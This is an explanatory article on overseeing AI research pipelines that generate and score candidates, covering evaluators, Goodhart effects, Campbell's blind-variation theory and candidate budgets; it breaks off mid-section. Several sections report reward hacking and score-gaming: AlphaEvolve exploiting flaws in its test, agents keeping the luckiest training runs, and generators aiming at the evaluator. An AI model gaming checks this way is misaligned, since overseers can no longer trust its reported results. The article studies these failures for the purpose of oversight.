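# Overseeing automated research that generates and filters many candidate ideas

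## How a research pipeline that generates and filters ideas works

Some AI systems do research by producing many possible answers to a problem, scoring them all and keeping the few that score best. Such a system is called a *pipeline*, and each answer it proposes is a *candidate*. A candidate may be an idea, a program, a proof, a molecule or a method for training another AI model. The *generator* proposes candidates and is usually one or more large language models, the kind of AI that also powers chatbots. The *evaluator* scores the candidates, and a *selection rule* determines from the scores which ones the pipeline keeps, builds on or reports.

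Programmers have generated and filtered candidate designs for decades using evolutionary algorithms, which make small random changes to a design, test the results and continue from the better ones. Random changes to the text of a computer program nearly always break it, which limited what the method could do. A language model can write changes that make sense as code, and since 2023 researchers have used that ability to search for new mathematics, faster software and better training methods.

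### One run, step by step

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system whose runs are simple enough to follow from start to finish, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of the problems they gave it was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line, from all the points whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2 in a given number of dimensions. In eight dimensions, the search space contains around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to check one by one.

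A person first writes the task description. For cap sets, this has two parts, a function that counts the points in a proposed set and a skeleton program that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities. The starting version gives every point the same priority.

Each round then goes as follows. The selection rule picks two earlier programs from an archive, favouring short ones with high scores. The pipeline puts both into a prompt, the worse one first, and asks the language model for the next version. The evaluator runs the new program and counts the points in the set that comes out. If the program crashes, takes too long or breaks the no-three-on-a-line rule, the pipeline discards it; otherwise the program enters the archive with its score, and the next round can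 build on it. In outline:

```
archive = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents   = select(archive)             # selection rule
    candidate = generator(task, parents)    # language model writes a new version
    score     = evaluator(candidate)        # run it and measure the result
    write candidate, score, parents to the search log
    if candidate is valid: add it to archive
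report the best candidate in archive
```

FunSearch splits the archive into "islands" that develop separately, because always building on the single best program would soon produce only minor variants of it. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from a copy of a top program on a surviving island. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the language model, typically with 15 machines generating programs and 150 processors scoring them. In eight dimensions, the search produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known.

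The archive holds the candidates that may still be useful, while the *search log* in the outline holds every candidate, including failures, with its score, its code and what it came from. An overseer needs the log because the winner gives a poor picture of the run. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected full logs from 121 runs of four such systems, each run lasting 100 rounds. They traced each run's best program back to its starting point, and the chain was typically only four steps long on programming contests and six on mathematical problems. Most of the remaining rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the result.

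### From FunSearch to teams of agents

FunSearch could evolve only one function of ten or twenty lines, and it needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes. Its successor, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, work towards several scores at once and spend hours testing one candidate. It needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions, because it uses stronger language models and shows them more of what earlier rounds found. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. Google also used it to improve the scheduling of jobs in its data centres.

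The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao then tried the system with two colleagues on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. According to the team's own paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), in most of this work AlphaEvolve wrote programs that search for a mathematical object within a fixed time, say 100 seconds, rather than programs that construct one. A single search program may try millions of objects, so a log with a few thousand entries can stand for billions of attempts.

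In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a research problem to a team of AI agents that chose their own experiments and shared their findings, with no prescribed sequence of steps. Such a team still generates, scores and selects ideas, but some of the selection happens inside an agent's reasoning, when it drops an idea after a bad first result.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest public example so far, from September 2026, in which about 10,000 agents running at once took 88 hours to prove that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speeds. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported a cost in the "millions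 of dollars". Staff set some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite, encouraged different approaches, and later passed the most useful insights from one group to another. The company had started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and several others, and it moved agents to Navier–Stokes when a related, easier question was solved. More than half of the tokens were used on the other problems.

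### Kinds of evaluator

Translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took a further 17 hours. Few research questions can be tested that strictly. How reliable a high score is depends on the kind of evaluator that produced it, and six kinds are common.

| Evaluator | How it scores a candidate | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Software checks each step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
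| Scoring program | Code runs the candidate and computes a number, such as the size of a set | Whether the number covers everything the user wants |
| Benchmark | The candidate works through a fixed set of test problems | How it does on problems outside the set |
| Laboratory test | People or robots carry out the experiment and measure the outcome | Measurement error, and whether the effect holds elsewhere |
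| Model as judge | A language model reads the candidate and grades it | Whether the grades track real quality |
| Human reader | An expert reads the candidate and forms an opinion | Mistakes the expert misses, and everything nobody had time to read |

An evaluator's speed matters as much as its strictness, because a loop of thousands of rounds needs thousands of scores. For this reason, Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to problems that can be scored automatically, leaving out tasks that need manual experiments. Pipelines for fields that need such experiments often put a faster evaluator before the slow one. In Google's AI co-scientist, for example, language models rank biomedical hypotheses before anyone tests one in a laboratory.

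Many pipelines combine several kinds of filter. AlphaEvolve can put a candidate program through increasingly difficult tests and drop it at the first poor result, so that only promising programs reach the expensive tests. When users want a quality that is hard to compute, such as whether a program is simple enough to understand, a separate language model can grade that quality and add its grade to the other scores.

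The evaluator can also change during a project. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. During the search, a scoring program measured the sets. In three dimensions, a second AI system then proved a formula for their size, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a proof checker, which confirmed it. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* treats AI-made mathematics as acceptable only once a computer or an expert has confirmed the proof. Outside mathematics, there is often no equivalent of either check, and the score from the search may be the only evidence.

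### Why a top score can mislead

Someone overseeing a pipeline has to establish that the reported gain is real, that the winning idea does what people wanted, and that the run produced nothing dangerous. The top score is evidence only about the first two. An evaluator that measures how well a molecule binds to its target does not measure whether the molecule is poisonous, and rejected candidates can be as hazardous as the winner. A high score can also mislead about the first two points, for three reasons.

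One is luck, because most measured scores are the candidate's true quality plus some error, and the highest of a thousand scores probably belongs to a candidate whose error was favourable. Wen and colleagues saw their agents exploit this by training a model many times from different random starting values, keeping the version that scored best, and using it to train the next generation. Picking the best of several runs does no harm when the evaluator makes no errors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their search several times on some problems to get their best result, and published a statistical analysis of the runs alongside it. For a cap set this is fine, because anyone can count 512 points and check that no three lie on a line.

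A score can also be accurate without measuring what the researchers want. In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to rebuild a published construction meant to work for prime numbers of any size, but the scoring program could test only a finite range of primes. AlphaEvolve reproduced the construction, then scored slightly higher by adding small tricks that happen to work well for small primes. The improvement is real and will reappear each time the test is repeated, but it doesn't help with a statement about arbitrarily large primes. Such gaps are hard to see in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which unstated constraints they had to write into the task before the system produced valid solutions.

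The third reason is that a candidate can exploit a flaw in the test to score well without achieving even what the test was supposed to measure. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. Suppose the task is to find a function that is never negative. No program can check infinitely many values, so the evaluator checks a grid of them, and a function that dips below zero between the grid points will pass. Georgiev and colleagues met this problem, among others, and described a "cheating phenomenon". It requires no intent, because a loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep candidates that exploit flaws in the test. Georgiev and colleagues tried to close such gaps beforehand where they could. When they searched for a polygon with certain equal distances between its corners, they divided the error by the square of the shortest side so that crowding corners together would not improve the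 score.

Luck, mismatch and exploitation are all forms of Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the terms of *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), luck is *regressional* Goodhart, where choosing the highest measurements also chooses the largest errors. A mismatch is mostly *extremal* Goodhart, where selection favors candidates in a region where the measure no longer follows the goal. Exploitation is *adversarial* Goodhart when an agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. It is closer to extremal Goodhart when a search without such an agent happens to find candidates that the evaluator scores wrongly.

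The final number rarely shows which of these has happened, or whether any has. Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 series of winning programs from programming contests, where the pipelines had seen only the public test score, and rescored them on the hidden tests that decide the contest. For two of the four systems, at least 30 per cent of the problems showed overfitting, meaning that the programs had become fitted to the public tests in particular. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve both raised their public scores, but on the hidden tests ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points and OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

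## Judging before a run how much can be foreseen

Before a run starts, someone usually has to approve the question, the budget, the methods, or perhaps a list of the ideas themselves. That approval is more useful the better people can predict which candidates will succeed. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for more than sixty years about how far such success can be foreseen in general. They work in evolutionary epistemology, which treats the growth of knowledge as a process of variation and selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the field has one branch on how brains and senses evolved and another on how ideas and scientific theories change. The second includes an argument about foresight that applies directly to research pipelines.

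### Campbell's argument

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a 1960 paper on "blind variation and selective retention" that real gains in knowledge have to come from exploration "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind". His last paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997), reprints the core of the argument. Campbell compares a modern physicist with a remote, virus-like ancestor. The physicist knows vastly more about the world, and none of that knowledge came ready-made from outside. At each step, some creature had to learn something it could not have worked out from what it already knew. If it had correctly anticipated the result, it would only have been using existing knowledge. The successful explorations began as blind as the failed ones, and the difference lay in the environment they met.

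In Campbell's theory, a variant is blind if knowledge of its success played no part in producing it. It doesn't have to be random, although many readers have understood him that way, and *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) describes the new ideas in his theory as emerging randomly, like genetic mutations. Gary Cziko, whose book *Without Miracles* (1995) extends the theory to many fields, gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card who has to try the 10,000 possible PINs. Even if the thief goes through them in order from 0000 to 9999, the search is blind because the thief has no idea which one will work.

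Campbell's process needs a source of variants, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way to preserve and reproduce the selected ones. In one of his examples, the immune system responds to a toxin by making many different antibodies, then mass-produces the few that happen to fit. In FunSearch, the language model supplies the variants, the scoring program selects among them, and the archive preserves the selected ones.

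The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar view at about the same time. In Popper's account, scientists put forward conjectures that go beyond their evidence and then try to refute them. A theory that survives could still be refuted later, and its survival means little if the tests were easy. Both men argued against the idea that the mind absorbs knowledge passively, by observing regularities until a general law becomes obvious.

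### Internal tests that stand in for the world

If every new idea needed a full trial against the world, learning would be slow and often fatal. Campbell therefore adds two claims to his thesis. The first is that creatures have shortcuts, such as vision and thought, which contain knowledge of the environment that earlier blind trials produced. The second is that each shortcut also involves blind trials of its own at some level, but these are faster and safer. For example, someone looking for a way across a room tries out routes by eye instead of bumping into obstacles.

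Campbell called such an internal test a *vicarious selector*. Principia Cybernetica Web explains that retained knowledge rejects bad trials before the environment can, so the trials that do reach the environment are no longer wholly blind. That knowledge can itself vary and undergo selection, which produces a nested hierarchy of selectors. For example, a pipeline might screen molecules with a computer model, test the best in a laboratory, and send the best of those to a clinical trial. The computer model is a substitute for the laboratory test, which is itself a substitute for testing in patients.

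### Blindness as a matter of degree

Campbell gave examples of blindness but no exact definition. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has been his most prolific defender. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the dispute had lasted half a century because neither side had defined its terms. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes each idea with three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, is the initial probability that the person comes up with the idea. The second, *u*, is how useful the idea turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. From these he calculates:

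```
sightedness  s = p × u × v
creativity   c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)
```

The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the idea. Suppose an unlikely idea (*p* = 0.1) proves very useful (*u* = 0.9), and its author had an informed hunch that it would be useful (*v* = 0.5). Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41, and its sightedness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.05. Changing only the author's prior knowledge, from a hunch to near certainty (*v* = 0.9), lowers creativity to about 0.08 and raises sightedness to the same figure.

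High and low values of the three numbers give six typical cases:

| Case | *p* | *u* | *v* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine expertise | high | high | high | Solving a quadratic equation with the formula |
| Ruling out in advance | low | low | high | A modern chemist never considers phlogiston, a discarded theory of burning |
| Failed prediction | high | low | low | An established theory makes a firm prediction that turns out wrong |
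| Lucky guess | high | high | low | A common catalyst works for a new reaction and nobody knows why |
| Tinkering | low | low | low | Playing around with no particular use in mind |
| Discovery | low | high | low | Archimedes' "Eureka" |

A lucky guess and routine expertise differ only in *v*, so someone who sees only the result can't tell them apart. Simonton warns that a lucky guess may be a fluke that works only under unreliable circumstances, and recommends finding out why it worked. The same advice applies to the idea a pipeline ranks highest.

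Foresight also depends on what people know about the whole set of options. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he had four combinations to try and knew that one had to fit, so *v* was about 0.25 for each. A fossil hunter who opens a new site doesn't know whether it holds any fossils.

Simonton's numbers describe one person's thinking. In a pipeline, a generator proposes ideas and a person approves them, and the two may have different information. The approver's *v* is the one that matters for advance approval.

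### Objections to the theory

Many critics have said that discoverers do not search blindly, because knowledge guides them. Sanches de Oliveira (2022), in *From Something Old to Something New*, recounts an example from the philosopher Paul Thagard. Galileo may not have set out to find moons around Jupiter, but his interests and background knowledge made him far more likely to think "Jupiter has moons" than something useless like "Rome has toes". Sanches de Oliveira replies that blind variants need not be equally probable, and that the selection step would remove the nonsense anyway. Thagard's example shows some foresight, but not much, because Galileo could rule out "Rome has toes" from what he already knew but had to keep observing to find out whether the points of light near Jupiter were moons or stars.

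The psychologist Robert Sternberg also objected that creative people direct their search, and once called the theory a "conventional religious faith". Simonton answers that such critics rarely define what makes an idea sighted. By his own definition, a perfectly sighted idea is a routine one. Heuristics such as drawing an analogy or working backwards from the goal are far from perfectly sighted, because they fail so often that their results still need testing. Campbell's theory can also explain where good heuristics come from, since they are shortcuts that survived earlier trials.

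That explanation preserves the theory, but it still means that a researcher with good heuristics has some idea of what will work, no matter how blindly earlier researchers found those heuristics. *The Predictive Creative Mind* cites the further argument that completely undirected variation would be too inefficient for the complex, ill-defined problems people try to solve by generating ideas. *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* describes a broad consensus that human creativity is partially sighted.

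The psychologist Liane Gabora rejects the comparison with evolution. Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, argues that natural selection explains change only if variation is close to random. If the generation process already favours good variants, that bias explains the improvement. In her view, creative people generate a few possibilities intelligently, and each one changes the standard for the next, so Picasso never judged two sketches for *Guernica* by quite the same criteria. She also sees no way to establish which ideas descend from which. Gabora (2014), in *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity*, adds that Darwin explained how improvements accumulate even though animals do not pass on the bodily changes they acquire during their lives. This puzzle does not arise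 for ideas, because people pass on improved ideas all the time.

Simonton has conceded much of this. He now considers it a mistake to have called the theory Darwinian, and points out that Campbell's 1960 paper did not cite Darwin. Some of Gabora's objections are also weaker for pipelines than for people. FunSearch scores every candidate for a problem with the same program, which provides a fixed standard, and a search log records each candidate's parents, which makes its descent traceable. A team of agents that revises its plans as results come in is more like Picasso. Gabora's point about biased generation applies to both kinds of system. When a strong language model proposes the candidates, some of the improvement comes from the model, and an overseer who examines only the evaluator will miss that contribution.

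Another worry is that the theory is trivial. If "blind" only means that researchers can be wrong, nobody would disagree, and Gabora complains that creators obviously do not know at the outset exactly how they will do a task. Cziko admits that Campbell sometimes wrote as if the theory were true by definition. But he thinks the claim that *all* gains in knowledge need blind variation could in principle be false, since one can imagine gaining knowledge through prayer or passive absorption. Simonton says the theory would be refuted as an account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people generally got their best ideas on the first try.

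These replies only partly succeed. Simonton derives the need for blindness from a definition of creativity that includes surprise, and he accepts that anyone who rejects the definition can reject the theory. Fallibility is also a much weaker condition than blindness. Weather forecasters are fallible, but they know enough about tomorrow's weather to be worth consulting. The case against advance approval holds only if *v* is low, and no general theory can show that it is low for a particular run.

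### How blind a language model's proposals are

A language model starts with knowledge acquired by backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections directly to reduce its errors. Cziko treats this as an exception to Campbell's thesis, because the network learns from its errors without any selection among variants. He compares such learning to cutting a key from the marks that a lock has left on a blank. He also thought that networks trained this way coped badly with large, unpredictable changes, but he was judging the networks of 1995, and today's models cope with far more. He also argues that when known parts combine into something with new properties, people cannot predict those properties from the parts, so someone has to test the result. This argument does not depend on the size of the network.

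A model trained on the literature can avoid many ideas that have already failed and favour methods that worked on similar problems. FunSearch needed about a million samples and AlphaEvolve needed thousands, which gives a rough idea of how much it helps to have better-informed proposals. But if one success still takes thousands of trials, the answer is far from known in advance. OpenAI had agents argue both sides of the Navier–Stokes question, which would have made little sense if anyone had been sure of the answer.

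Part of the saving in blind trials is also only apparent. When AlphaEvolve writes a search program, the model chooses a promising way to search, but the blind trials still happen inside the program, much as Campbell described for shortcuts in general. Someone who reads the program before it runs can judge its search method but not the object it will return.

A model's readiness to propose an idea is also not good evidence that the idea will work. In Simonton's terms, *p* can be high while *v* is low, for instance when a technique is common in published papers but nobody has tried it on this problem. A fluent explanation of why the idea should succeed can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

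The overseer can measure foresight on a small scale before the main run. The generator and the human reviewers each rank a batch of candidates before the evaluator scores them, and the overseer compares the rankings with the scores. If the reviewers' favourites score no better than the rest, their approval does not help predict scores on that problem. If the favourites score better, approval is useful evidence for similar candidates, though perhaps less so for ones that depart further from the literature. The exercise measures how well people foresee the score, which is not much use if the score is a poor guide to what they want.

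Simonton proposes that another sign of blindness is when the order in which ideas appear is unrelated to their quality. This sign is harder to use on a pipeline that keeps building on its best candidates, because scores may rise over the rounds even if nobody can tell which of the next ten changes will help.

### What approval in advance can control

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 would work, and a panel chooses about 100 for testing. If the panel has no foresight, it approves good and bad candidates at the same rate, so on average it picks 1 good candidate and 99 bad ones, the same proportion as in the full set. There is less to test, but the panel has rejected, on average, nine of the ten working ideas. If the panel instead has some foresight and approves half of the good candidates and a tenth of the bad ones, it picks 5 good candidates and 99 bad ones. The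 share of good candidates is almost five times higher, but about 95 per cent of the approved candidates will still fail.

The blinder the candidates are, the less approving them one by one can control the outcome. Control has to come instead from limits on what the generator may propose, from the evaluator and selection rule, and from checks on whatever survives. For example, FunSearch could change only the priority function, so any working program returned a set of points that the evaluator could check. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files, which makes it more useful but leaves more for the evaluator and later checks to catch.

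A limit of this sort is a kind of advance approval for a whole class of candidates. The person who sets it needs to know the worst that any candidate in the class could do, but not which one will succeed. The worst case is often much easier to judge for a ten-line function than for an agent that can install software and run its own experiments.

A reviewer who can't predict whether a training method will work may still see at once that it uses private data or costs too much. Someone could likewise have banned the trick that Wen and colleagues' agents used, keeping the luckiest of many training runs, without knowing whether it would raise the score. Advance review is therefore still useful for vetoing what people already know is unacceptable, although it will miss dangerous results that nobody planned.

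The argument fails more seriously when the test can do harm. Campbell's internal tests are useful because a bad idea wastes only a moment's thought and hurts nobody. An evaluator that runs code on an isolated computer keeps that advantage, but a drug trial does not, nor does an experiment by an agent with access to systems that people rely on. In those cases, checking afterwards may be too late to prevent harm, so poor foresight becomes a reason to approve fewer and smaller trials.

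Foresight can also improve during a run, at a rate that depends on the problem. Cziko contrasts the thief guessing a PIN, where a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, with a farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser, who can keep adding more until the yield begins to fall. On other problems, a search can settle on a good solution and miss a better one. If a drug lowers blood pressure a little at a low dose, hardly at all at a medium dose and most at a high dose, a cautious search that starts low would stop too early. A second approval after a pilot run can be much better informed than the first on a problem like the farmer's, but on one like the thief's the pilot only removes a few wrong answers.

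The argument is hardest to apply when the generator knows more than its overseer. Campbell's scheme relies on the selector to separate good variants from bad ones, and assumes that the variants arose without regard to the selector. A language model that can read the evaluator's code, or has seen the scores of a thousand earlier candidates, may be able to predict what will score well. It can then aim its proposals at the score, but may still be unable to foresee which ones will meet the real goal. Surviving selection is then weaker evidence that a candidate is good, so later checks need to include something the generator could not anticipate.

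### The evaluator as a vicarious selector

An evaluator substitutes for testing a candidate in the world, as sight substitutes for bumping into things, and it can be wrong in similar ways. Campbell's last paper gives two conditions for trusting what we see. Eyes must have been useful in the environment where they evolved, and the object in view must have helped produce the belief about it. For an evaluator, the first condition is that its scores have tracked real quality on candidates like the present ones, and the second is that the candidate's quality produced this particular score.

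Campbell illustrates the second condition with radar. An echo makes it plausible that an aeroplane is overhead, although a compact flock of birds might produce a similar echo. A detailed pattern in the echo adds confidence, unless the radar equipment itself could have produced it. The small improvements that AlphaEvolve found with tricks for small primes were suspect in the same way, because they came from the limited range of primes in the test. An overseer can ask whether some feature of the evaluator would explain a gain equally well.

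Better equipment reduces such effects without removing them. Campbell compares knowledge to a street scene in mosaic, where the size and colour of the stones limit what the picture can show. Smaller stones allow a finer picture but still limit it. Evaluators have similar limits. For instance, FunSearch's 20-minute limit ruled out any program that needed an hour to build a better set.

Selection does not guarantee truth either. Campbell observed that the free churches his relatives attended in the Appalachian mountains varied, competed and multiplied by much the same process as scientific theories. Languages also change and branch, but Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal. Surviving a thousand rounds of selection shows that a candidate suits the evaluator. Whether it suits anything else depends on how strongly the evaluator's judgments depend on facts about the world.

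A slower, more direct test can check the evaluator, as a laboratory result checks a computer model's prediction, but that test is usually a stand-in too. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* describes Campbell's view that validation is a continuing process that will often never be complete. People have to stop checking at some point, and when it is sensible to stop depends on how much harm a wrongly accepted candidate could do.

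## Setting how many candidates to generate and how varied they are

When nobody can predict which candidates will succeed, the people running a pipeline can still choose how many to generate and how varied to make them. Generating more candidates improves the best one, but each addition helps less than the last. Increasing variety can improve the best candidate much faster, but it also produces more bad ones.

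### The best of many draws

Suppose that the quality of candidates follows a bell curve, that no candidate's quality depends on another's, and that the evaluator makes no errors. On average, the best of N candidates then has this quality:

```
expected best = mean + spread × k(N)
```

The spread is the standard deviation of quality across candidates, and k(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can calculate k(N) from the probability that all N draws fall below a given level, which is the probability that one draw does, raised to the power N.

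| Candidates (N) | k(N) | Gain from doubling N |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.14 |

Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 costs a hundred times as much and improves the expected best by 1.34 standard deviations, while doubling the spread of the 100 candidates improves it by 2.51. If the mean is 0 and the original spread is 1, the expected best is 5.02 for 100 candidates with the doubled spread and 3.85 for 10,000 with the original spread. Reaching 5.02 without increasing the spread would take about 2.2 million candidates.

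Making candidates more varied usually lowers their average quality, because unusual candidates fail more often. Suppose added variety doubles the spread but lowers the mean by one of the original standard deviations. With a single attempt, the more varied set is worse on average. With four attempts the two options are about equal, since k(4), the expected best of four draws in standard deviations above the mean, is 1.03. With 100 attempts, the best candidate from the more varied set is expected to be better by 1.51 of the original standard deviations.

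Near-duplicates, by contrast, reduce the gain over the mean. If the qualities of any two candidates have correlation r, the gain falls to spread × √(1 − r) × k(N), because whatever the candidates share raises or lowers all of them together. With r = 0.75, 10,000 candidates do no better than about 23 independent ones. Duplication is a practical problem with language models, since Chenglei Si and colleagues found that most of the thousands of research ideas a model wrote for them were duplicates.

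Many problems do not fit the bell curve. A proof, for example, either works or fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing a success and 3,000 have a 95 per cent chance. If the generator keeps trying an approach that cannot work, p is zero and more attempts are useless until it tries something else. In other fields, a few candidates are far better than the rest, so generating more candidates helps more than the table suggests. This is true of scientific papers, at least when they are measured by citations.

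### Output and luck in scientific careers

Simonton's "equal-odds rule" for creative careers holds that the share of a person's works that succeed stays about the same, on average, however many works the person produces. The years with the most successes are therefore usually the years with the most attempts and the most failures.

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tested a related idea on 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. The researchers counted the citations each paper had received ten years after publication and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Most physicists published that paper early or in mid-career, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, so changes in how many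 papers they published over time were enough to explain it.

Some scientists still have better chances than others. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper's impact was drawn from the same distribution, but it could not explain why people whose other papers are well cited also have the most successful top papers. Their second model multiplies the luck of the project (*p*) by a personal factor (*Q*) that stays fairly constant through a career. On a logarithmic scale, luck had a variance of 0.93 and the personal factor 0.21, so most of the variation between papers came from luck.

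The personal factor still made a large difference to the best result. According to the model, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the best one to collect 30 citations on average, whereas 100 papers by someone with a *Q* of 10 should include one with 250. Doubling the output adds about 7 citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's, an increase of roughly a fifth in both cases. This suggests that replacing a weak generator in a pipeline can improve the best result far more than running it for longer. But *Q* only summarizes past citations. The researchers could not say how much it reflects ability and how much education, institution or field, and their data left out people who quit science early.

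*And, not or*, a study of quality and quantity in scientific publishing, uses one member of the US National Academy of Sciences with more than 1,000 publications to show the effect of sample size. Larger random samples of those publications tend to have a higher maximum citation count and a lower minimum. Shuffling citation counts among each author's papers gave nearly the same results as the real data. A larger pipeline run should likewise contain worse candidates as well as better ones.

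Other data fit the equal-odds rule less well. *How Many Is Too Many?* compares researchers' annual output with the share of their papers that rank among the most-cited 1 per cent. If the rule held exactly, that share would not change with output, but in the social and behavioural sciences it clearly rises. In medicine and the natural sciences, it rises up to about 10 papers a year and then levels off, though in the natural sciences it rises again between 30 and 50. These comparisons are between people, so the share may rise because good researchers publish more, not because publishing more improves anyone's odds.

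The timing result also depends on the measure. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* repeats the shuffling test with a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing what it built on. Researchers in both physics and computer science published their most disruptive paper earlier than chance would predict.

### Unusual combinations

Many theories of invention treat a new idea as a new combination of existing ones, which gives researchers a way to count variety. Lee Fleming's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (2001) used patent citations to study inventions with unfamiliar components or new combinations. These were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, so they included both failures and breakthroughs. This is the formula's trade-off of a lower mean for a larger spread, and it favours whoever can make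 many attempts.

An idea can add variety without being unusual in every respect. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) examined which journals appear together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. It compared how often each pair of journals occurred with how often the pair occurred after a computer randomly rewired the citations between papers. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* appeared with *Experientia* much more often than chance would predict, and with *Life Sciences* much less often. The study then gave each paper two scores, one for its typical pair and one for its more unusual pairs.

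The researchers called a paper a hit if it was among the most-cited 5 per cent after eight years. The hit rates were:

| Typical pairs | Unusual pairs present | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
| Highly conventional | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05 |

The most successful papers thus added something unusual to a very familiar base. Citations peaked when a paper's typical pair of references was more conventional than in 85 to 95 per cent of papers. Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7 per cent of papers with three or more authors and 36.1 per cent of single-author papers, but the rest of the references were equally conventional in both groups.

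Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used a stricter standard of novelty. They trained a model on earlier publications to predict which combinations would appear next, and called those it rated improbable surprising. They scored keywords and cited journals separately, across 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be among the 10 per cent most cited. Papers with the most surprising journals were four times as likely, and those with both about five times. The most surprising patents were also about twice as likely to be hits. This is compatible with Fleming's lower average, because a hit rate describes only the top of the distribution.

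Both measures of novelty are crude. Journal pairs only roughly represent pairs of ideas, and Uzzi and colleagues found that only 40.1 per cent of journal pairs from different disciplines were rarer than chance would predict. Authors also choose references partly to look respectable. Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry rather than his new calculus, and a conventional reference list may similarly hide an unconventional idea. Keywords list a paper's elements without showing how the authors combined them.

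A more serious problem for pipeline designers is that the studies cover only published or patented work. Shi and Evans expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on the scepticism that new work has to survive in peer review. If reviewers reject most surprising papers and accept only the strongest, the published ones will do much better than surprising attempts in general. A generator's raw output hasn't been filtered in this way. The studies also show only associations, so they can't establish that making a given project more surprising would improve it.

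Citations are also not the same as quality. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* says they depend on field and social dynamics and miss aspects of value such as originality or use in medicine. Judging papers by prizes gives different results. In Shi and Evans' data, Nobel-winning papers had highly surprising keywords but less surprising journals than the average paper. They suggest that prize committees, which usually belong to one discipline, undervalue work that crosses disciplines.

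### How to divide a budget between width and depth

A pipeline's operators can measure results directly instead of relying on citations. If the pipeline improves its candidates over many rounds, the operators have to choose its *width*, the number of independent searches they launch, and its *depth*, the number of rounds each search runs. The number of candidates is width multiplied by depth.

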